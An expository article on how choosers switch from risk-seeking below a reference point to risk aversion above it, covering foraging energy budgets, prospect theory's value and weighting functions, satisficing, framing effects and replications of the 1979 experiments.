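# Risk-seeking below and risk-averse above a reference point

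## What it means to switch between seeking and avoiding risk

An attitude to risk is a tendency to favour or avoid options whose results are uncertain. Psychologists, biologists and designers of learning algorithms have all described choosers that prefer the riskier option when they are below some level that matters to them, and the safer option when they are above it. The level may be what a person already owns, a target, or the food an animal needs to live through the night. One unchanging rule can produce both halves of this pattern, so the chooser's preferences need not change when it crosses the level. At least three quite different rules produce the pattern. How often real people and animals behave this way is more disputed.

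Suppose an animal can have either 10 units of food for certain or an even chance of 0 or 20. If it needs 8 units to survive the night, it will live if it takes the sure food, but die half the time if it gambles. If it needs 15, it will die if it takes the sure food, but live half the time if it gambles. An animal that always picks the better chance of survival will therefore take the sure food in the first case and gamble in the second. Its options and aim are the same in both cases, so its choice changes only because it needs more food.

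The requirement is this animal's reference point, the level that outcomes fall above or below. Some reference points are the status quo, such as a person's present wealth. Others are goals, such as an aspiration level, which is the result a chooser would regard as good enough. A threshold is a reference point at which the real consequences change abruptly. A bird that goes to roost one unit short of what it needs dies overnight, whereas a shopkeeper who misses a private sales target by one sale loses very little.

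### Measuring the attitude

The mean of an option is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. For the gamble, the mean is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 10, the same as for the sure food. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean, using the same weights. Both results of the gamble lie 10 units from the mean, so its variance is 100, while the sure food has a variance of 0. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is measured in units of food, so the gamble's is 10 units.

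A chooser is risk-averse if it prefers the less risky of two options with the same mean, and risk-seeking if it prefers the more risky one. (Biologists usually say "risk-prone".) The means must be equal because otherwise a chooser could prefer the riskier option just for its higher average payoff. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) describes an experiment in which dogs and wolves chose between a pellet of dry food and an option that produced either their favourite food or a stone. The wolves preferred the second option. That does not make them risk-seeking, because the options differed in the kind of food as well as in variability. The result does not show how wolves would choose between fixed and variable amounts of the same food.

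The certainty equivalent measures a chooser's attitude to risk. It is the sure amount that the chooser finds exactly as good as a given gamble. If our animal would swap the gamble for 7 sure units but for nothing less, its certainty equivalent is 7, and the 3 units between that and the gamble's mean are its risk premium. A positive premium indicates risk aversion and a negative one risk-seeking. Houston and Rosenström remark that the insurance business depends on risk aversion and the gambling business, in a way, on risk-seeking. An experimenter can find the certainty equivalent just by offering choices, without any theory of what the chooser values.

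### Curved value functions and Jensen's inequality

Theorists explain attitudes to risk using a value function V, which assigns a worth V(x) to each outcome x. The expected utility of an option is the average worth of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the chooser takes the option with the highest expected utility. If V is a straight line, expected utility depends only on the mean outcome, so the spread of outcomes matters only when V is curved.

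A function is concave if, for any two outcomes a and b and any weight λ between 0 and 1,

V(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≥ λV(a) + (1 − λ)V(b).

If a value function V is concave, a straight line between two points on its curve never rises above the curve, and each extra unit adds no more value than the one before it. If V is convex, the line never falls below the curve, and each extra unit adds at least as much as the last. Jensen's inequality extends this from two outcomes to any number. The average of the outcomes' values is at most the value of their average if V is concave, and at least that if V is convex. An expected-utility maximiser is therefore always risk-averse if V is strictly concave and always risk-seeking if V is strictly convex.

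The square root is an example of a concave function. With it, ten sure units are worth √10, or about 3.16. The gamble is worth 0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √20, or about 2.24, so the sure food is worth more. The certainty equivalent is 5, the sure amount whose square root is about 2.24, and the risk premium is 10 − 5 = 5.

For a convex example, let the value be the square of the amount. The sure food is now worth 100 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 400 = 200. The gamble is worth more, and its certainty equivalent is √200, or about 14.1 units, which is above its mean of 10.

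A chooser with the square-root function is risk-averse at every level of food, and one with the squared function is risk-seeking at every level, so neither switches. A switch requires a function that is neither concave throughout nor convex throughout. The survival example has such a function, because enough food is worth 1 and too little is worth 0. For the animal that needs 8 units, the sure food is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it prefers the sure food, as it would with a concave function. For the animal that needs 15, the sure food is worth 0 and the gamble is still worth 0.5 on average, so it prefers the gamble, as it would with a convex function.

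With functions of this kind, an animal's preferences can also be neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking overall. Houston and Rosenström consider an animal with a lower step for surviving the night, worth 5 in their illustration, and a higher step for surviving and reproducing, worth 7. If every option has a mean between the two steps, a sure result is worth 5. An option with moderate spread reaches the higher step half the time and the lower step otherwise, so it is worth 6 on average. An option with a wide spread also reaches the higher step half the time, but the animal starves otherwise, so the average is 3.5. The animal therefore does better with moderate variance than with either none or a lot.

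### Outcome risk and unfamiliarity

So far "risk" has meant the spread of an option's possible results around their mean, which is best called outcome risk. Decision theorists and biologists also mean this spread when they write of risk-seeking. In everyday use, "risk" means the possibility of harm. *The two faces of risk* (Autzen, 2023) distinguishes the two meanings and shows that, in the case discussed here, an option can have more spread but a lower chance of harm. The animal that needs 15 units and gambles chooses the option with more spread, which cuts its probability of death from 1 to one half. It is risk-seeking about food but could be called risk-averse about dying.

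Confusing risk with unfamiliarity is a more serious mistake. All the calculations above assume that the chooser knows what each option yields and how often. Most choosers have to find this out, and an option is unfamiliar when they are uncertain about its mean yield, which can happen simply because they have seldom tried it.

Outcome risk and unfamiliarity can differ widely, as an example with two patches of food shows. A forager has visited the first patch 400 times and found 0 units on about half the visits and 20 on the rest. Outcome risk is high, with a standard deviation of 10, because the forager cannot predict which amount it will find next. But unfamiliarity is low, because the typical error in its estimate of the mean is only 10/√400, or half a unit. The second patch yields exactly 10 units on every visit, but the forager has been there only once. Outcome risk is zero and unfamiliarity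 is high, because the forager cannot tell from one visit whether the patch always yields 10 units or whether that visit was unusually good or bad. More visits reduce unfamiliarity but do not change a patch's outcome risk.

Economists already distinguish between risk, ambiguity and uncertainty. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) use "risk" only for situations in which the chooser knows the probabilities. They use "ambiguity" when the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, and "uncertainty" when nobody can list the possible outcomes beforehand. Unfamiliarity is closest to ambiguity, but it is a matter of degree and comes from too few trials, so more trials can reduce it.

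The difference matters when interpreting experiments. Non-human animals can't be told the odds, so, as Houston and Rosenström note, they must learn what the options offer before anyone can test their attitude to variability. Suppose an experimenter stops training birds after each has made two visits to a feeder that gives 0 or 20 with equal chances. About a quarter of the birds will have found it empty both times. If those birds then avoid the feeder, they may do so because they expect little food from it, so their choices are weak evidence of their attitude to variability.

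### Where the three rules come from

The idea of measuring outcomes from a reference point predates the experiments that made it famous. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage tried to explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets by drawing a utility curve over total wealth, with a convex stretch between two concave ones. Harry Markowitz objected in "The Utility of Wealth" (1952) and moved the origin of the curve. According to the summary of a University of Oxford talk on that paper, utility depends on the deviation from customary wealth rather than on wealth itself, and is bounded above and below.

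Markowitz's evidence was an informal survey, which Scholten and Read, in *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis and a Prospect-Theoretical Interpretation*, describe. Each question set a sure amount against one chance in ten of an amount ten times as large, so that the means were equal. The respondents preferred the following:

| Amounts | As a gain | As a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents for sure, or a 1/10 chance of $1 | the gamble | the sure loss |
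| $1 million for sure, or a 1/10 chance of $10 million | the sure gain | the gamble |

For large sums, this is the switch described at the outset, with people seeking risk below the reference point and avoiding it above. For small sums, the pattern is reversed. Markowitz weighted values by unadjusted probabilities, so the shape of the utility curve alone had to explain the whole pattern. Moving up from customary wealth, the curve is first convex and then concave. Moving down, it is first concave and then convex.

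Later tests have supported Markowitz's proposal more for gains than for losses. In the studies that Scholten and Read review, choices became more cautious as gains grew, much as he had proposed, but as losses grew, choices shifted in either direction or not at all. In their own experiments, most people followed Markowitz's pattern for gains, but for losses they split into five groups, including people who always gambled, people who never did and people with no clear pattern. A theory of the switch that rests on majority preferences may therefore not describe any typical person.

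In their 1979 prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky kept the reference point and simplified the curve. Under their rule, the first of the three, a person chooses by a value function that is concave above the reference point and convex below it.

Biologists came to the subject separately. Before 1980, most foraging models assumed that an animal should maximise its mean intake. Thomas Caraco and colleagues drew attention to variability in 1980. Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, tested birds at different rates of food intake to see whether their preference between constant and variable rewards depended on meeting their daily energy costs. Also in 1981, David Stephens modelled the problem mathematically for a small bird in winter that must reach a critical level of reserves by dusk. The bird should choose whichever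 food gives it the best chance of reaching that level. Biologists draw from this the energy budget rule, which predicts that animals will choose variable food when their expected reserves fall short and constant food when they suffice.

The remaining rule derives from the work of Herbert Simon, who doubted that people can do the calculations that expected utility requires. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed a much cruder value function, with one value for satisfactory outcomes and another for unsatisfactory ones, and the aspiration level as the boundary. In Simon's example, a homeowner regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon's first answer to the objection that sellers prefer $25,000 to $16,000, though both are satisfactory, was that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A seller can calculate the best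 acceptance price only if they know the probabilities of all future offers. Without that knowledge, a seller can start with a high price, adjust it as offers come in, and take the first offer that meets it.

In a 1956 paper, Simon used the term satisficing for searching until an option meets the aspiration level and then keeping it. Behavioural ecologists largely neglected the paper, even though it centres on a hypothetical organism foraging for the food it needs to survive, as the biologist Nigel Franks points out.

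Satisficing does not by itself imply gambling. In one version of Simon's model, the chooser looks for an alternative whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. The animal that needs 8 units can take the sure food, but the animal that needs 15 has no such alternative, because the sure food is too little and the gamble may leave it with nothing. Simon allowed that the chooser might then lower its aspiration level or search for alternatives it had not yet considered. Lowering the level would not keep the animal from starving, so it is left with searching. Simon had seen people search in a similar way when he gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, at odds they could not compute. They disliked that option and tried to invent others that depended less on chance.

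A satisficer that falls short of its aspiration level thus seeks something new, which may or may not have a wide spread of outcomes. Simon also observed that one way to learn what an alternative yields is to choose it. Risk-sensitive satisficing (RS), the third rule, builds on that kind of learning. It subtracts the aspiration level from each option's mean reward, multiplies the difference by the number of times the learner has tried that option, and selects the option with the highest score. The "risk" in its name refers to unfamiliarity, and the formula does not include the variance of the rewards.

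## How a curved value function reverses the attitude to risk

Prospect theory explains both risk aversion and risk-seeking with one value function, which is concave above the reference point and convex below it. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) justified this shape in *Prospect Theory* by analogy with perception. It is easier to tell a 3° change in room temperature from a 6° change than a 13° change from a 16° change. They proposed that people respond to money in the same way. The difference between gaining 100 and gaining 200 seems larger than the difference between gaining 1,100 and gaining 1,200, and the same usually holds for losses.

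Diminishing sensitivity means that another unit matters less the further an outcome already is from the reference point. Above the reference point, each extra unit gained adds less value than the one before, so the curve is concave. Below it, each extra unit lost takes away less value than the one before, so the curve flattens as losses grow, which makes it convex.

Kahneman and Tversky did not expect everyone's curve to be this smooth. For someone who needs $60,000 to buy a house, the curve may rise much more steeply near that sum, and a loss that forces a family to sell its home may hurt far more than a slightly smaller loss. Sums like these can make the curve convex for some gains and concave for some losses.

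### An even chance of 100 or nothing

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the curve a formula. For an outcome x, measured in dollars from the reference point,

V(x) = x^0.88 if x is zero or more,

V(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x is less than zero.

The exponent of 0.88 curves each half of the function slightly, whereas an exponent of 1 would make each half a straight line. The multiplier 2.25 is the loss aversion coefficient, which makes a loss count for more than a gain of the same size. Both numbers are medians from fitting the formula separately to each of 25 graduate students' choices.

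Suppose a person can have $50 for certain or an even chance of $100 or nothing. Under the formula, $100 has a value of 57.5, so the gamble has half that value, or 28.8. The certain $50 has a value of 31.3, so the person takes it. The gamble's certainty equivalent, the sum with a value of 28.8, is about $45.50. This is $4.50 less than the gamble's mean, so the person is risk-averse.

When the gains become losses, the choice is between losing $50 for certain and an even chance of losing $100 or nothing. Losing $100 has a value of −129.5, so the gamble is worth −64.7. The sure loss is worth −70.4, which is worse, so the person gambles. The certainty equivalent is about −$45.50. The person is therefore risk-seeking, because they would pay that much to avoid the gamble but would not pay $50, its average loss.

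In the reflection effect, preferences reverse when equal losses replace gains. In this example, the bend in the curve alone causes the reversal. The second $50 gained adds less value than the first, so it is not worth risking the first $50 to get it. The second $50 lost also hurts less than the first, so risking that further loss is worthwhile for a chance of losing nothing.

### Why loss aversion does not cause the gambling

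Loss aversion does not explain the preference for the gamble in the second choice, because the loss aversion coefficient, k, multiplies the value of both options. The gamble is worth −k × 0.5 × 100^0.88 and the sure loss is worth −k × 50^0.88. Changing k therefore leaves their order unchanged, and the gamble's certainty equivalent is −$45.50 whether k is 1, 2.25 or 10. If the exponent were 1, the value function would be straight and the two options would be equally bad for any k, so even a person who hated losses intensely would have no reason to gamble.

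The same cancellation means that choices among pure losses cannot measure loss aversion. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that only mixed gambles, which can end in either a gain or a loss, reveal the loss-aversion coefficient.

Loss aversion affects behaviour in mixed gambles. *Prospect Theory* observes that most people dislike an even chance of winning or losing the same sum, and dislike it more as the sum grows. This implies that the curve is steeper for losses than for gains. Tversky and Kahneman asked their students how large a gain would make up for an even chance of losing $100, and the median answer was $202. Their formula predicts a larger gain, about $251.

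For this reason, the switch does not happen exactly at the reference point. The table below shows one gamble as its mean rises from $50 below the reference point to $50 above it. The gamble has equal chances of ending $50 above or $50 below its mean, and the alternative is the mean for certain. The certainty equivalents come from the 1992 value function.

| Sure amount | Gamble | Certainty equivalent | Choice |
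|---|---|---|---|
| −$50 | −$100 or $0 | −$45.50 | gamble |
| −$25 | −$75 or $25 | −$27.60 | sure amount |
| $0 | −$50 or $50 | −$11.70 | sure amount |
| $25 | −$25 or $75 | $3.80 | sure amount |
| $50 | $0 or $100 | $45.50 | sure amount |

The person with a sure loss of $25 is below the reference point and still refuses to gamble. Under this formula, the person starts to prefer the gamble when its mean is about $33 below the reference point. That distance also depends on the size of the gamble. If the gamble ended $5 above or below its mean, the preference would change when the mean was about $3.30 below the reference point.

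The risk premium is $4.50 in the bottom row but more than $21 in the row above it. Most of the caution this value function produces near the reference point therefore comes from loss aversion, and curvature adds little.

### How large is loss aversion?

With a coefficient of 1, the two halves of the curve would mirror each other and the preference would change exactly at the reference point. A larger coefficient moves the change further down. Many later authors adopted 2.25, though it came from 25 students whose pay did not depend on their choices. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. In the example above, a coefficient of 1.955 would put the change about $31 below the reference point, close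 to the original result.

Other researchers doubt that the average person is loss-averse at all. Eldad Yechiam and Zeif re-analysed the same data, using only gambles whose gains and losses were equal in size and came in no set order. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports that the coefficient was then just 1.07, which would put the change only about $3 below the reference point. Zeif and Yechiam had already run five experiments with 2,001 participants, presenting gains and losses symmetrically and in random order. According to FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, they found no loss aversion for small amounts.

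An average may also obscure differences between two kinds of people. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues surveyed 3,000 people in representative US samples, using real incentives. About half were loss-tolerant, meaning they accepted gambles that included a loss and had a negative expected value. For someone with a loss-aversion coefficient below 1, the same arithmetic puts the change of preference above the reference point, so they would still gamble when slightly ahead.

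The coefficient is a single number only if the exponent is the same for gains and losses. Brown and colleagues explain that if the exponents differ, the estimate depends on the units, so a study that measures in cents will get a different coefficient from one that measures in dollars.

### Weighting the probabilities

The calculations so far multiply each outcome's value by its probability. Prospect theory instead multiplies the value by a decision weight, which is how much a given probability counts in the choice. Sensitivity to changes in probability also diminishes with distance, in this case from two natural boundaries, impossibility and certainty. A rise of ten percentage points therefore matters more from 0 to 10 per cent, or from 90 to 100, than from 30 to 40.

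*Prospect Theory* uses an example from Richard Zeckhauser, in which someone forced to play Russian roulette can pay to remove one bullet from the gun. Most people feel that they would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although both removals lower the chance of death by the same amount, one sixth.

The 1992 weighting function for a probability p is

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

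where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If c were 1, each weight would equal the probability. With these lower values, small probabilities get too much weight and moderate and high ones too little. An even chance has a weight of about 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses.

These weights do not describe mistaken beliefs, since a person can know that a coin is fair and still give heads a weight of 0.42. The people in these experiments read the exact odds, so the only risk they faced was in the outcome.

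With the weights included, the chance of gaining $100 is worth 0.42 × 57.5, or about 24.2, and its certainty equivalent falls from $45.50 to about $37. The chance of losing $100 is worth about −58.8, and its certainty equivalent rises from −$45.50 to about −$41. The students' median answers were $36 and −$42. Underweighting an even chance makes a possible gain less attractive and a possible loss less frightening, so it strengthens both risk aversion above the reference point and risk seeking below it. In the table of mixed gambles, it also moves the point where the preference changes from about $33 to about $25 below the reference point.

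Even with a straight value function, the weights would produce the switch, giving certainty equivalents of about $42 and −$45. For gains, the weights move the certainty equivalent further from the mean than curvature alone does. Tversky and Kahneman credited the weighting function with the reflection pattern and said that the curved value function enhances it.

Later estimates attribute nearly all of the risk aversion at even odds to the value function. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers. Its average parameters, in a common form of the weighting function, give an even chance a weight of about 0.495, so weighting has almost no effect. With an average exponent for gains of about 0.67, the certainty equivalent is about $35. This is almost the same as before, so a single gamble cannot show how much of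 the attitude comes from the value function and how much from the weights. According to *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), 24 per cent of the estimates for losses imply a curve without the required convex shape.

Kahneman and Tversky had tried to isolate curvature in 1979. They asked people to choose between a 25 per cent chance of 6,000 and a gamble with a 25 per cent chance of 4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of 2,000. In the original theory, all three outcomes have the same weight because they are equally likely, so the weight cancels. A preference for the second gamble then means that V(6,000) is less than V(4,000) + V(2,000), as a concave curve requires. Most respondents preferred the second gamble, but most preferred the first when the amounts were losses.

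The 1992 version complicates this argument. Under the original weights, a person could in principle prefer an option that was plainly worse, so Tversky and Kahneman changed how gambles with several outcomes are weighted. An outcome's weight became the weight for the chance of doing at least that well minus the weight for the chance of doing better. The 4,000 still gets w(0.25), or 0.29, but the 2,000 gets only w(0.5) − w(0.25), or 0.13. With these weights and an exponent of 0.88, the formula predicts the opposite of what most people chose, for both gains and losses. The exponent would have to be below about 0.63 to predict the majority's choice for gains.

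### The fourfold pattern

People give small probabilities too much weight, which can reverse their attitude to risk on both sides of the reference point. A 5 per cent chance of gaining $100 has a mean of $5. With curvature alone, its certainty equivalent is $3.30, so a person would rather have the $5. But the weighting function raises the 5 per cent to about 13 per cent, which raises the certainty equivalent to $10. The person then prefers the gamble, as buyers of lottery tickets do. For a 5 per cent chance of losing $100, the weight is about 11 per cent and the certainty equivalent is about −$8, so the person would rather pay $5 for certain, as buyers of insurance do.

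Tversky and Kahneman measured certainty equivalents by having a computer ask students to choose between each gamble and a series of sure amounts, and then a finer series around the point where the student's preference changed. The next table compares the median results with the values from their formulas.

| Chance of $100 | Mean | Gain: median result | Gain: formula | Loss: median result | Loss: formula |
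|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $14 | $10 | −$8 | −$8 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 | $25 | −$23.50 | −$25 |
| 50% | $50 | $36 | $37 | −$42 | −$41 |
| 75% | $75 | $52 | $53 | −$63 | −$59 |
| 95% | $95 | $78 | $77 | −$84 | −$83 |

For losses, a certainty equivalent above the mean is closer to zero than the mean is. At probabilities of 50 per cent and higher, the students were risk-averse for gains and risk-seeking for losses. At 5 per cent, both attitudes reversed. These four combinations are called the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all of them.

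Overweighting a small probability is necessary for this reversal but not enough, because the curved value function has the opposite effect. For a gain, the weight must be large enough to overcome the concavity, so with the 1992 exponent w(p) must exceed p^0.88. The same condition makes a person risk-averse about a loss. With the 1992 weights, it holds for probabilities up to just under one in four. The switch that a curved value function predicts is therefore reliable only for moderate and high probabilities.

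People still favour long shots when the payments are large. Tversky and Kahneman describe experiments in which Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata paid students in Beijing about three times their normal monthly income in a single session. The average certainty equivalent of a 5 per cent chance of winning was three times the gamble's expected value. But the students showed little risk aversion at moderate and high probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to asking the students for a selling price, because people tend to name higher prices than their choices between gambles and sure amounts would imply.

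Real insurance and gambling fit the pattern less well. *Prospect Theory* concedes that people often insure against losses of medium probability, although the theory predicts they would rather take the risk, and that they sometimes ignore a small chance of disaster. The power formula also implies that the attitude to risk cannot depend on the size of the stakes, because multiplying every outcome by the same number multiplies the certainty equivalent by that number. Markowitz's respondents, however, gambled for $1 but not for $10 million.

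Recent experiments raise a more basic doubt about whether the weights express an attitude to risk at all. Imai and colleagues cite work by Ryan Oprea (2024), who removed the risk from such choices while keeping them just as complicated. People still responded too weakly to differences in the stated probabilities, as they do in real gambles. If the difficulty of the calculation produces much of the fourfold pattern, people's decisions to buy lottery tickets and insurance may reflect their attitudes to risk less than prospect theory assumes.

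## What people choose between described and experienced gambles

The first evidence for prospect theory came from questionnaires. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky asked students and university staff to choose between imaginary gambles over sums of Israeli pounds, posing the same problems once with gains and once with losses. The stakes were large, since a typical household then took home about 3,000 pounds a month, but nobody won or lost any money. The table shows how many people chose the riskier option.

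| Safer option | Riskier option | Chose riskier option, gains | Chose riskier option, losses | People asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% | 92% | 95 |
| 90% chance of 3,000 | 45% chance of 6,000 | 14% | 92% | 66 |
| 25% chance of 4,000 and 25% chance of 2,000 | 25% chance of 6,000 | 18% | 70% | 68 (gains), 64 (losses) |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% | 42% | 95 |
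| 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 73% | 30% | 66 |
| 5 for certain | 0.1% chance of 5,000 | 72% | 17% | 72 |

In the top three rows, most people avoided risk for gains and sought it for losses. The top row shows more risk aversion than the definition requires, because four in five people chose a sure 3,000 pounds over a gamble with a mean of 3,200. When the amounts were losses, 92 per cent chose the gamble, accepting an extra average loss of 200 pounds for a one-in-five chance of losing nothing.

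Preferences also reverse in the fourth row, but that reversal reveals little about attitudes to risk. The 20 per cent chance has a mean gain or loss of 800, and the 25 per cent chance has one of 750. Someone who cared only about the mean would choose the 20 per cent chance for gains and the 25 per cent chance for losses, as the majorities did.

At very low probabilities, the pattern reverses. Most people preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 to a sure gain of 5, and most preferred a sure loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. Each gamble has the same mean as its sure alternative, so most people were risk-seeking for gains and risk-averse for losses, as the overweighting of small probabilities predicts.

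### The same outcomes described as gains or losses

Someone who loses 3,000 pounds ends up poorer than someone who gains 3,000, so these problems change the final outcomes as well as the side of the reference point. Kahneman and Tversky therefore wrote a pair of problems with identical final outcomes. They asked 70 people to imagine receiving 1,000 pounds and then choosing between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. Of these, 84 per cent took the certain 500. Another 68 people imagined receiving 2,000 pounds and then choosing between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Of these, 69 per cent gambled. Both groups were choosing between 1,500 pounds for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, so no value function over final amounts can explain both majorities.

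Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, posed a similar choice about lives. Students read that an unusual Asian disease was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes to combat it. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72 per cent chose the certain option. In the other version, 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of 155 students chose the certain option.

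The programmes are the same in both versions, but the reference point is 600 deaths when the text counts people saved and no deaths when it counts people lost. Psychologists call such a change in choice a framing effect because it comes from how the options are described.

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the disease experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples, leaving out the word "Asian" and naming each sample's country. They found a significant effect in 31 of the samples, and the differences between samples were no larger than chance would produce. But the effect was about half its original size, with a standardised difference of 0.60 instead of 1.13, or a gap of a little under 30 percentage points between the two wordings instead of 50.

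Some of the effect might come from how people read the sentences. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" that at least 400 will die. On that reading, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second. David Mandel suggested that this ambiguity causes the framing effect, and that removing it eliminates or greatly reduces the effect. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, reran the experiment with precise wording and still found the effect.

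The COVID-19 pandemic made the imaginary choice much more realistic. In autumn 2020, Gaines asked 1,000 Americans how their state should loosen its restrictions, with 600 deaths a week at stake (*Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, 2025). The certain option was only about 5 percentage points more popular when outcomes were described as lives saved rather than deaths, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

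This might mean that people ignore the wording when the danger is real, but other results suggest otherwise. The gap was about 20 points among respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID, although this group was too small for a firm conclusion. Gaines also compared 11 other estimates from 2020. Most were at least as large as the one from the 36 samples, but none was as large as the original.

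### Repeating the 1979 problems in 19 countries

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They used hypothetical stakes, adjusted to local household incomes. When they pooled the countries, 16 of the 17 results matched the original. One of the 16 was the problem with a 20 per cent chance of losing 4,000, where neither the original respondents nor the new ones had a clear preference.

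Most effects were smaller than in 1979, including 77 per cent of those measured in individual countries. A third of the participants had heard of loss aversion, but this had little influence on their choices, so familiarity with the theory does not explain the decline. Small early studies tend to overestimate effects, and the original samples had between 64 and 141 people.

The researchers used five pairs of problems to test the reflection effect directly. For each pair, they checked whether choices differed between gains and losses in the same direction as in 1979.

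| Pair of options, as gains and as losses | Countries where the effect replicated |
|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of 4,000 | 19 of 19 |
| 90% chance of 3,000, or a 45% chance of 6,000 | 19 of 19 |
| 0.2% chance of 3,000, or a 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 16 of 19 |
| 5 for certain, or a 0.1% chance of 5,000 | 12 of 19 |
| 25% chance of 3,000, or a 20% chance of 4,000 | 3 of 19 |

Ruggeri and colleagues report that the reflection effect replicated at an overall rate of 73 per cent, and they call it weaker than the other effects. The two pairs with high probabilities, where people should avoid risk for gains and seek it for losses, replicated everywhere. The failures came from the low-probability gambles, where prospect theory predicts the opposite pattern, and from the pair in which a person could make both popular choices by comparing only expected values. In that last pair, the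 pooled respondents split almost evenly for both gains and losses, so there was no clear group preference to reverse.

The results also varied with how participants were recruited. About a quarter of the participants came from a paid online panel, and their choices between a sure 5 and a small chance of 5,000 did not differ significantly between gains and losses. Among the other participants, all five gain-loss pairs replicated.

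Prospect theory was compatible with 91 per cent of people's paired choices, but this is a lenient test. Two choices between two options can turn out in four ways, and the researchers counted only one of the four against the theory, so random choices would have fit it 75 per cent of the time. Expected utility theory allows two of the four and accounted for about 44 per cent of the pairs, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from random choices.

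### The size of the effect

Researchers estimate the curvature of the value function to measure how strongly people prefer an option, which the share of people who prefer it does not show. Imai and colleagues, whose meta-analysis draws on the choices of about 52,000 people, measure curvature as 1 minus the exponent in the power formula. A straight value function has a curvature of 0, and higher values mean a stronger bend. The average is 0.33 for gains and 0.29 for losses, so the exponents are 0.67 and 0.71.

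These averages give a certainty equivalent of about $35 for an even chance of gaining $100, the same as before, and about −$37 for an even chance of losing $100. The first is $15 below the gamble's mean and the second is $13 above it, so the risk seeking for losses is almost as strong as the risk aversion for gains.

Imai and colleagues estimate a 95 per cent probability that a new study would find the expected curvature for gains. But the amount of curvature is hard to predict, and even a long list of study characteristics, including the type of participant, the reward and the continent, explains only about half the variation.

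The most important characteristic is how the experimenter asks the question. Some studies offer one pair of options at a time. Others present a gamble beside a list of sure amounts and find the amount at which the person switches between them. Estimated curvature is about 0.25 lower in the studies that use lists. Ignoring probability weights, a fall in curvature from 0.33 to 0.08 would raise the certainty equivalent of an even chance of $100 from about $36 to $47, and shrink the risk premium from $14 to $3. These comparisons are across studies, so other differences may contribute, but a fixed attitude to risk should not depend so heavily on the form of the question.

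### Do the same people switch?

Most people in a group may avoid risk for gains and most may seek it for losses, but the two majorities may not be the same people. If 60 per cent choose the sure gain and 60 per cent choose the risky loss, the share who do both could be anything from 20 to 60 per cent. John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker raised this problem in 1980, when they distinguished reflection across a group from reflection within a person.

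Larger majorities are stronger evidence that individuals switch between gains and losses. In the 1979 choice between a 90 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 45 per cent chance of 6,000, 86 per cent took the safer option when the amounts were gains, and 92 per cent took the riskier one when they were losses. If the same 66 people answered both problems, at least 78 per cent of them must have switched, but the original article does not make clear which problems appeared together in a questionnaire.

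The same 150 people answered two problems together in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 article. When offered a sure gain of $240 or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000, 84 per cent took the sure gain, although the gamble had a slightly higher mean. When offered a sure loss of $750 or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000, 87 per cent gambled. Both of these choices were made by 73 per cent of people, so most individuals switched from avoiding risk with gains to seeking it with losses.

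But 73 per cent is also the share we would expect if people's answers to the two questions were unrelated, because 0.84 × 0.87 = 0.73. If some people had a more strongly curved value function than others for both gains and losses, they would tend to make both popular choices, and the share would be higher. It could not have exceeded 84 per cent, so this is a weak test. Still, the result gives no sign that people who are more cautious about gains are also bolder about losses.

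Together, the two popular choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two unpopular choices give the same chances of winning $250 or losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When another 86 people saw the combinations written out, all of them chose the better one.

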